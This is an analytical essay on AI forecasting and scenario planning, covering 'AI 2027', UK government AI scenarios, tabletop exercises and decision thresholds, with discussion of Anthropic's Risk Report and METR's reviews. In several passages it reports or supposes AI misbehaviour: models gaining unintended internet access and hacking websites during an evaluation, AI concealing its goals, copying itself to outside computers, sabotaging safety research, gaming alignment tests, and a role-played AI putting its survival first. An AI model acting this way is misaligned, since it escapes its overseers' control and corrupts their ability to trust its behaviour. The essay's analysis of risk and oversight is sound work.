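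Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended *AI 2027* as a "scenario-type prediction" that can help people notice important questions. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would continue. The interview is good evidence that the story reached someone who could act on it, but very little evidence that it changed what he believed. A reader who already thought of AI as a race could find plenty in the story to support that view.

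### Fifty months from anywhere

The most technical objection to "AI 2027" concerned the forecast behind the dates. The authors had relied partly on AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. In one version of their model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take:

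5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

In the model, AI's time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI can initially do tasks that take fifteen minutes or only fifteen seconds. The blogger titotal pointed out in 2025 that this assumption largely fixed the date in advance, since the abilities of current AI systems hardly affected it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed with some of the criticism and revised the model.

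The authors have since become more critical of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". One was that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. Another was that nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need before it could replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to estimate how much AI already speeds up programmers' work and extrapolate from that.

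A more practical objection was that a company earning billions from its customers would not devote most of its resources to internal research, the way OpenBrain does. So far this has been a reasonable criticism of the plot, though it has been a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has evidently been able to sell its models to many customers while also using them for research. The evaluation organization METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

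Many readers also took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", in which they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, 2029 a 12% chance and 2030 a 10% chance, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that it is wrong, and the median is 2030. The note is correct, but readers who remember only the title will not know about this distinction.

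Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, says in *AI Futures blogging and AMA* that he also compiled a post of some of the best objections and the team's responses. Shell's planners did not need to respond publicly to objections from outsiders.

### Later, then earlier again

The authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, changed their dates several times over the next year and a half. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely.

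Two months later they graded the story's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted one. If they had expected an improvement in ten months and it took fifteen, the pace would be about 67%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that overall progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on pace. They calculated the 65% figure by grouping the predictions into categories. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

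The authors graded their own work, which is not ideal, but readers can still see that progress in 2025 was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and by roughly how much. Nobody can measure the accuracy of Shell's scenarios that precisely.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The August update made their forecasts slightly earlier still.

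The biggest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

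All the update's authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their largest reason was METR's report, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, AI's share of the speedup would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. But the authors tried several other methods, such as extending recent trends in how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated, and most pointed to 2027 or the first half of 2028.

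### What a missed date would prove

The authors asked readers to judge the story's accuracy, so a missed date should count against it, and they can't say afterward that accuracy was never the point.

If the purpose had been reperception, the date would matter less. Wack's planners misjudged the timing of the oil disruption by about two years, but managers who understood why the exporters would stop raising production were still better prepared. The equivalent in "AI 2027" is a chain of causes in which AI speeds up AI research, companies and governments feel unable to slow down, and the systems become too capable for people to check. Someone who began to take that chain seriously in 2025 could have learned something true even if it took until 2032 to happen.

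The length of the delay would still matter, because preparation takes time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. A government that expects AGI within a year may have to use its existing legal powers, while one that expects it in fifteen years can train inspectors and negotiate a treaty. The advice accompanying the story also depends on timing. The 2025 text said the story was not a recommendation, but the November update calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, which would be hard to say if its median forecast were 2045.

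A better test of the story's reasoning would ignore its dates. If companies automated nearly all their coding and AI research was no faster two years later, the story's central mechanism would be wrong. The November estimates suggest that this part of the story is holding up well.

A correct date for fast AI research would be weak evidence about whether AI systems will hide their goals or whether Washington will ignore a warning. Yet if 2027 goes roughly as "AI 2027" describes, many readers will probably trust the whole story more, just as many would have dismissed it all if progress had stalled. Someone who gave up on the scenario when its authors postponed their dates in December 2025 would have had to reconsider eleven months later, though neither change had much to do with the parts of the story about control.

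Readers do seem to treat "AI 2027" as a prediction. Bengio called it one even while praising it as a way to notice questions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who took part in an exercise based on the story, repeatedly calls it a forecast. These are only two well-informed readers, but they are following the authors, who label the story a "scenario forecast" on their website. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the same team, describes "AI 2027" as a descriptive forecast and says the team's next big scenario will be prescriptive, showing roughly how the US government should act. It argues that many AI policies fail the test of writing a plausible story in which the policy helps. This approach is much closer to wind tunnelling, and it is meant for a particular decision-maker.

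### Five futures and no odds

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials, wrote five AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced them in June 2026. In the new scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. Progress continues at the current rate in "Augmented Growth", where most people keep their jobs, and in "Transformation Economy", where many lose them. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses human experts from 2029 and conceals goals of its own.

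For the original set, more than 70 experts helped choose five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and the team defined two extreme outcomes for each. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then checked every pair of outcomes, and if two could not plausibly occur together, it could discard all eight combinations that contained both. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the team split one uncertainty in two, rewrote every scenario, and added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities.

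The office says that the scenarios are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood is outside the report's scope. It argues, as Frank Knight did, that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. But the office rewrote its scenarios because three years of data had changed the outlook. It also makes some unqualified forecasts. For instance, AI's capabilities "will continue to increase" in all five scenarios, which Wack would have called a predetermined element.

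Even when scenarios carry no probabilities, whoever picks them decides how wide a range of futures they cover. In the fastest of the five, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. In November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues gave roughly even odds that something very similar would happen before 2028. A department that tests its plans against all five scenarios will therefore not test them against AI that capable arriving that early.

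The office reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This is evidence of demand, but not of changed beliefs or decisions. The only example the office describes in detail is from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adopted the framework and assumed that AI would be highly capable. The department dropped the two slow scenarios, extended the other three further into the future, and examined what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response.

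This careful work resembles what van der Heijden recommended, although he would have held the interviews before choosing the scenarios. The department also dropped the slow futures, which is close to giving them a low weight, though it said it did so because the other three were more useful for testing its policies. The case study describes the method but doesn't name a policy that the department changed.

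Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, complain that the government's scenarios explore possible worlds without specifying what the government must be able to do in them. They wrote their own library of AI crises, such as a model copying itself onto rented computers. For a crisis like that, one can ask which agency would notice, who would be in charge, and what legal power would let them shut the model down. They checked the crises against the government's five worlds and found that every crisis could happen in at least two of them, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The two kinds of work look complementary, since an official can use the broad scenarios to ask whether a plan for hospitals makes sense and a specific crisis to ask who would respond.

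### Cabinet ministers for a day

Tabletop exercises put the official inside such a crisis. The people who run them rarely aim to predict anything. Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises on AGI is "not prediction but preparedness". Participants play the most senior US security officials and have to recommend a response to the president.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. While the officials were working out how to pressure the developer, a second model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download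 and run it, so there was no longer a single company to pressure.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and afterward they wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as one. Watching them struggle with a decision they might really have to make gave the organizers better evidence than a satisfaction survey would. Other conclusions may have come more from the script. For example, after playing a game in which the government had no trustworthy way to evaluate AI risks independently, the officials wanted governments to be able to do so.

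The summary of these sessions does not include a measure of what the officials believed beforehand or identify any decision that the three governments have since made differently. Within a year or two, someone could easily check whether Germany, the Netherlands or France had adopted a threshold for an AI emergency, and whether the officials who attended had pushed for it.

The evidence from other exercises is mostly thinner:

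- In June 2024 more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident, as Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes. The organizers did not disclose what the incident was. One assessment, by josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, calls the exercise valuable but says that "information sharing", its main theme, was too broad a problem to solve.
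- In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports the participants' main conclusion, that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI within five years.
- In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives played out a crisis over Taiwan with AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

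None of these accounts shows that anyone's beliefs or decisions changed. The Canadian conclusion may have been new to the participants, or they may have already believed it and come for that reason.

Adler reports a change in his own thinking in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He played the AI in an exercise run by the "AI 2027" team, while other participants played the US president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. A dice roll determined his character's goals, which made it willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Playing such a role may well show someone how a dangerous system could exploit quarrels among the humans.

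But this is one participant's impression, and he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The exercise also has the pace of "AI 2027" built in. A player who leaves convinced that AI could improve that fast has learned it from the rules of the game. (The designers can adjust the rules. A later public version, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028.)

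Organizers of an exercise for twenty officials could easily measure changes in belief by asking the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports such a survey from a Harvard event (2026), where 89 people answered anonymously at the beginning and the end. Their average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no comparison group and the audience was already very worried, so the results are little evidence of whether the new estimates were better.

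### Whose questions are they?

Wack wanted scenarios to start from the concerns of the managers who would use them, and van der Heijden thought those managers should help make them. "AI 2027" does poorly on both counts. It has no particular user. More than 100 people, including dozens of experts, commented on it, but the authors asked them what would happen, whereas van der Heijden's interviewers asked clients what worried them. A health minister or a school principal will find few of their own decisions in it. It better suits people at an AI company or in the White House, because its endings depend on choices that only they could make.

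The British set does well on participation, since officials from 13 departments and other bodies joined the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. It does less well on concerns, because the office kept the scenarios broad so that every department could use them, and asks each department to work out what they mean for its own area. A department therefore gets a decision scenario, in Wack's sense, only if it does the kind of work the health department did.

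Exercises can meet both standards when the players have the same jobs in real life. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been running exercises about a catastrophic AI event and the public anger that would follow. These executives are clearly worried about such an event, and they will decide what to do if it happens. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a private exercise like this changed anything, or whether it improved the companies' safety or only their public relations.

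Officials who play someone else's part are further from van der Heijden's ideal. A civil servant who spends a day as a cabinet minister may understand ministers better, but she forms habits for a job she doesn't have. In most exercises, the organizers also write the crisis and the participants only respond to it. The exercise can therefore miss what puzzles the participants, unless someone asks them first.

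### One vivid future in many heads

By these standards "AI 2027" is the weakest of the three, although it has probably reached far more people than the others. Van der Heijden claimed that other people's scenarios mean little, which would lead us to expect the opposite. But, as with the South African scenarios, the authors and their readers had the same question, since by 2025 many people were wondering what AI would do. The story gave them something definite to argue about. Critics criticized its model in detail, the authors corrected it and published their grades, and other groups turned the story into exercises they could run themselves. A vaguer essay about the risks of AI would have been harder to criticize and would probably have taught people less.

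There is also a good case that "AI 2027" spread one picture of the future too widely. Adding details to a story makes it less probable but can make it seem more so, an error called the conjunction fallacy, and this one has many details. The uncertainty behind the scenario is published, but readers have to look for it. Even readers who consider both endings see only one account of how AI develops up to 2027.

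Governments have made this mistake with other threats. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for it and was then caught out by COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios the federal government used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed its list of the abilities it needed. Officials who have all absorbed the same story about OpenBrain could likewise prepare for a secretive American company with a runaway AI system and be poorly prepared for a model that anyone can download, like the one in the second half of the European exercises.

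This seems a reason to want more such stories. The authors' prizes for alternative scenarios were a sensible response. But to do much good, a rival story would have to be about as gripping as theirs and reach the same readers, who have little reason to look for another account of the future after finishing a convincing one.

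## Which decisions about AI risk depend on accurate probabilities

An official who has read several gripping stories about AI still has to decide which precautions to fund. She needs to know whether a disaster is likely enough to justify each one, which rarely requires an exact probability. Sometimes every serious estimate leads to the same decision.

### One dispute that matters and one that doesn't

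Suppose an AI disaster has a probability *p* and would cost *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *pL*(1 − *r*), and the official has also spent *C*. So she should take the precaution if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. If the precaution costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster, the threshold is:

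2 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 4%

If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, she has to work out who is right, because her decision depends on it. If they say 10% and 50%, she should pay either way, even though they are further apart.

Suppose her department then acts out the disaster. The players discover that two agencies each expect the other to contact the AI developer, and that a joint team would halve the risk for $0.3 billion. The threshold falls to 0.3 ÷ 50 = 0.6%. Both 1% and 10% are above it, so the dispute between them no longer affects whether to act. The table gives the expected gain from each precaution, in billions of dollars.

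| Precaution | If the probability is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, costing 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 23 |
| Joint team, costing 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 24.7 |

Wack and van der Heijden could fairly cite this exercise in support of their view, because it gave the official a better option without improving anyone's estimate, much as wind tunnelling led to the staged factory in South Africa.

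But once the joint team has halved the risk, the original precaution can only halve what is left, so its threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 8%. The experts who say 1% and 10% then agree about the joint team but disagree about whether to add the original precaution.

### Unknown losses, second chances and rivals

The formula treats the loss, *L*, as known, but for AI it isn't. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.04%. For someone who counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, nearly any precaution passes the test, but so does its opposite. A pause in AI development, for instance, might prevent one catastrophe but make another more likely by letting a less careful developer take the lead. When the losses on both sides are enormous, the official has to compare two small probabilities, and their accuracy matters a great deal.

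The formula also assumes that she decides once. Say the probability is 3%, just below the threshold. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 3, and taking the original precaution costs 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. But if she could first pay 0.5 for a test that reliably reveals the danger, and take the precaution only if it is real, her expected cost would be:

0.5 + 0.03 × (2 + 50) ≈ 2.1

Testing first is the best choice, provided the developer can still act on the result. Once she lets anyone download a model, she can't take it back, so releasing it means giving up the option to test before deciding.

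Finally, the threshold depends on how other people respond. If one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the pause may remove only 10% of the risk rather than 50%, which raises the threshold from 4% to 20%. Experts who put the risk at 10% would then disagree with those who put it at 50% about whether to pause. If the rivals are more reckless, pausing could even increase the risk, making *r* negative, and then no probability would justify pausing alone.

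### "Very unlikely" and "somewhat likely"

Whether a developer should release a powerful model depends on how likely the release is to contribute to a catastrophe. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead by holding the model back, so the lowest probability that would justify doing so may well fall within the range of estimates that reasonable people give.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the models the company had as of July 15. One part is about misalignment, which roughly means an AI system reasoning or acting in ways its developer would clearly object to. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic breaks this risk down into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. These are close to *p*, *L* and 1 − *r*.

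However, the argument's headings give likelihoods in words. Severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behavior broadly is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might read these as 2% and 80%, which leaves harm unmitigated in 2% × 20% = 0.4% of cases. Another might read them as 10% and 60%, which gives 10% × 40% = 4%. Both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

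Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

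This reason for reassurance will stop applying as the models improve. If one model carries a 1% risk and its successor a 6% risk, and the threshold is 4%, the company should release the first and hold back the second. If it used a method that couldn't distinguish between the two risks, it would release both.

Scenarios help here only up to a point. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could do great harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. But thezvi objects that a company can explain how it has dealt with eight listed dangers without showing that it could handle a ninth. Anthropic's monitoring is also open to doubt. By the same account, AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when it later reviewed its records on a large scale.

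In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI even over the next few months. She points out that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is aligned or because it learned to game them in training.

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless slowed some of their training in 2026 after a series of misalignment incidents. This makes sense if they lost little by slowing down. If a year's pause loses 2 units of value, a two-week pause loses about 0.08. Even if the short pause removed only 5% of the risk, its threshold would be 0.08 ÷ (0.05 × 100), or about 1.5%. A company can therefore justify a short pause on much weaker evidence than it would need for a long one.

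### Limits that nobody can check

A regulator might set a limit on risk, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe. A developer could hardly use a clean record to show that it had met this limit, because 95% confidence would require about 30,000 comparable models in a row without a catastrophe. The developer would have to rely on an argument about how the model works, and the METR reviewers found that Anthropic's argument fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

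A numerical limit is much easier to use for deciding which risks deserve attention. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. They note that some forecasts for advanced AI are now far above that probability. An expert who says 0.1% a year and one who says 10% both put the risk above the minimum, so officials don't need to decide between them, but they do need to decide whether it could happen within two years.

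Developers mostly use a different kind of limit, the *if-then commitment*. A company promises to take specified measures if its AI reaches some dangerous ability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends similar triggers for governments. For example, officials could review their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Scenario writers can help choose the triggers by working out what someone would observe before things went wrong.

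### 1.97 or 2?

Anthropic had an early-warning threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. In the public version of its August report, it put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the episode, reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97.

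METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

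So a trigger doesn't remove the need for probabilities when the measurement is uncertain and close to the line. But it can make the question easier. Suppose that taking the promised measures too early would cost the company 1, and taking them too late would cost 9. If the chance that it has crossed the line is *q*, it should act when:

9 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 10%

The central estimate was just below two and had a wide margin of error, so the chance was surely more than 10%. A company that had agreed on these costs beforehand would have had no reason to argue over whether the figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

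Outside reviews are also slow. METR published its review on November 5, just over sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. In a field moving this fast, a government that waits for an outside verdict before it starts to prepare may start too late. Officials should work out when they must act from how long the preparations take, and set the trigger early enough to allow for the delay in measuring.

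Companies can also change their own triggers. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in the same report in which it said where its models stood. thezvi expects any leading developer to change the line or find another way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. thezvi also expects such developers to be cautious with an obviously dangerous model, even if it has technically crossed no line. Those decisions might be reasonable, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgment, which the commitment was meant to avoid. Outside reviewers can put some pressure on a company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", and expected the company to revise the public version.

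### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers need accurate probabilities more than almost anyone. If a policy pays $100 million after an AI disaster, a fair yearly premium, before expenses and profit, is $1 million when the yearly chance of disaster is 1% and $10 million when it is 10%. Any error in the probability, however small, makes the premium too high or too low.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks. One team writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes. Underwriters, whose job is to judge risks for insurers, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers summarize the results, and the teams repeat the process. The idea comes partly from a US government questionnaire about terrorism, in which insurers estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive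 cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta under specified wind conditions.

An insurer that looks only at past losses can badly misjudge its risk. It might pay for two AI failures a year at $10 million each, an expected annual loss of $20 million. Scenario writers then describe a failure that hits thousands of customers at once. If the underwriters expect such a failure once in 200 years, at a cost of $20 billion, it adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, which means the insurer had been counting only a sixth of the total.

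But if the underwriters had said once in 50 years, the story would have added $400 million, and if they had said once in 2,000 years, only $10 million. The Atlanta question doesn't help estimate the frequency, because it covers the losses from the bomb and not the chance that someone sets it off. It is a precedent for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the work. Even that half is harder for AI, since physicists know how cesium spreads, but nobody has similar data on a disaster caused by a new kind of AI system.

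Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a story may well find it too likely. They also expect underwriting to calm some fears, since an implausible story should get a low probability. However, underwriters who judge many vivid stories one at a time may give probabilities that add up to too much, as Tetlock's experts did. Someone should also ask them for the chance of *any* AI catastrophe that year and compare it with the total. The harder problem is the catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Writing more stories should reduce their number but can't show how many are left, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't eliminate this uncertainty.

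### Nearly the same milestone, more than twenty years apart

For many government decisions, officials need to know when an AI capability will arrive as well as whether it will. Experts' estimates vary enormously, partly because surveys ask about different things.

In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 and discussed by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but they seem unlikely to keep paying people for 69 years to do work that machines do better. Describing the same milestone differently can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey is also dated, because AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

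In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would reach a milestone between these two, beating 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AI reaches the milestone this century. That assumption excludes any chance respondents gave to AI reaching it later or never, so these dates are earlier than they would otherwise be.

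By contrast, the forecasters behind "AI 2027" gave roughly even odds in November that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Some of the gap exists because the November forecasters had seen new evidence about the pace of research, and the rest is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say that even coworkers with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree widely about when such AI will arrive.

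Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Eighteen months of results can't settle a question about 2050, but if a group has underestimated progress so far, its dates are more likely to be too late than too early, and officials should plan for earlier ones.

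Officials who disagree about when such AI will arrive can still sort their options by how high the probability must be to justify each one. One official might give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2030, and another 8%. Training a few hundred inspectors might be justified above 1%, so both would do it. A law that stopped the largest training runs might be justified only above 20%, so they would disagree. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise continuing to invest in innovation whatever the timeline, letting changes in the labor market guide help for workers, and basing safety measures on what AI can do.

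### Questions that tell two futures apart

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by the policy scholar Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners first describe several distant futures. For each one, they work out what would happen early on if the world were heading there. They then turn these signs into precise questions for forecasters, whose answers can be scored.

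The British government's "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" scenarios can show how this works. Suppose the planners choose two yes-or-no questions about the next twelve months. In Take-Off, the chance of a "yes" is 80% for the first question and 60% for the second. In Slow Burn, it is 20% and 30%. If both answers turn out to be "yes", and the questions are independent within each scenario, the odds of Take-Off against Slow Burn rise by a factor of:

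(80 ÷ 20) × (60 ÷ 30) = 8

Ignoring the other scenarios, an official who thought these two equally likely should now give Take-Off a probability of 89%, and a skeptic who had given it 5% should now give it about 30%. Their estimates are still far apart, but both are above 20%, so the two now agree on any precaution worth taking above that probability.

Planners needn't wait a year, because the forecasts will change before then. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest in August 2026, according to de Neufville, so a department could probably soon keep forecasts on hundreds of questions up to date with little human effort.

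The method fails when the early signs are the same in both futures. Questions about test scores and sales can show how fast AI is improving. But an AI system that is successfully concealing its goals will look much like one that has nothing to conceal, and this concealment is the part of Take-Off that officials would most like to know about. If every question has the same chance of a "yes" in both futures, the answers don't change the odds, however accurate the forecasters are.

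Forecasts of this kind are also of little use for choosing what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They suggest asking conditional questions instead. If forecasters give a 22% chance of a serious AI incident without mandatory testing and 12% with it, testing seems to remove 10 ÷ 22, or about 45%, of the risk. A pair of conditional forecasts can therefore provide an estimate of *r*.

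Like other conditional forecasts, estimates of AI risk with and without required testing can mislead about cause and effect, because governments are more likely to require testing when AI already looks dangerous. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the policy would avoid this problem. Forecasters still couldn't be scored on both estimates, because the government will either require testing or not.

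### Preparing for a crisis without ranking the causes

A government needs to be able to do certain things in an emergency, whatever the cause. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from crises and ask what each would require, without estimating how likely it is. They consider four kinds of threat: people using AI to seize power, loss of control of AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

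They then rate the actions a government could take in each scenario, such as cutting off computing power. They ask whether the action applies, whether officials could take it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would do to others. The ratings give one ranking for a government that wants actions that usually help and rarely backfire, and another for a government that cares only about the very worst cases.

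In their pilot, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that held up, governments could start with these actions without first agreeing on how likely each crisis is. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions. Mobilizing institutions met this standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32%. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and it says the numbers are only illustrative.

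Ranking an action by the share of scenarios in which it helps gives every scenario the same weight. If one action helps in six of eight scenarios and another helps only in the other two, the first looks three times as useful. But if each of those two scenarios is ten times as likely as each of the six, the second action is more than three times as useful as the first. Mengesha and colleagues know that a user can add weights, but deliberately leave them out. A government with even a rough idea of the probabilities should rank the actions with and without them and see whether the order changes.

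The pilot also shows a problem with looking for cheap precautions one at a time. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if the government lacked any one of 12 of the 13 capabilities. Buying only one would therefore achieve nothing, and buying all twelve would cost 3.6 if each costs 0.3. If the full package halves a loss of 100, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above 3.6 ÷ 50 = 7.2%, so the experts who say 1% and those who say 10% would disagree about whether to buy it. Emergency planners can thus invest in general abilities such as coordination without accurate probabilities, but they may need them for a response in which every part has to work.

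### Precautions that also help in ordinary years

Resilience means the ability to keep going during a disaster and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack, but also for an ordinary one or a power failure. If a precaution brings other benefits worth *B*, its threshold becomes:

(*C* − *B*) ÷ (*rL*)

With the original figures and other benefits worth 1.5, the threshold falls from 4% to (2 − 1.5) ÷ 50 = 1%. If the other benefits are worth 2 or more, the hospital should take the precaution even if the chance of an AI disaster is zero.

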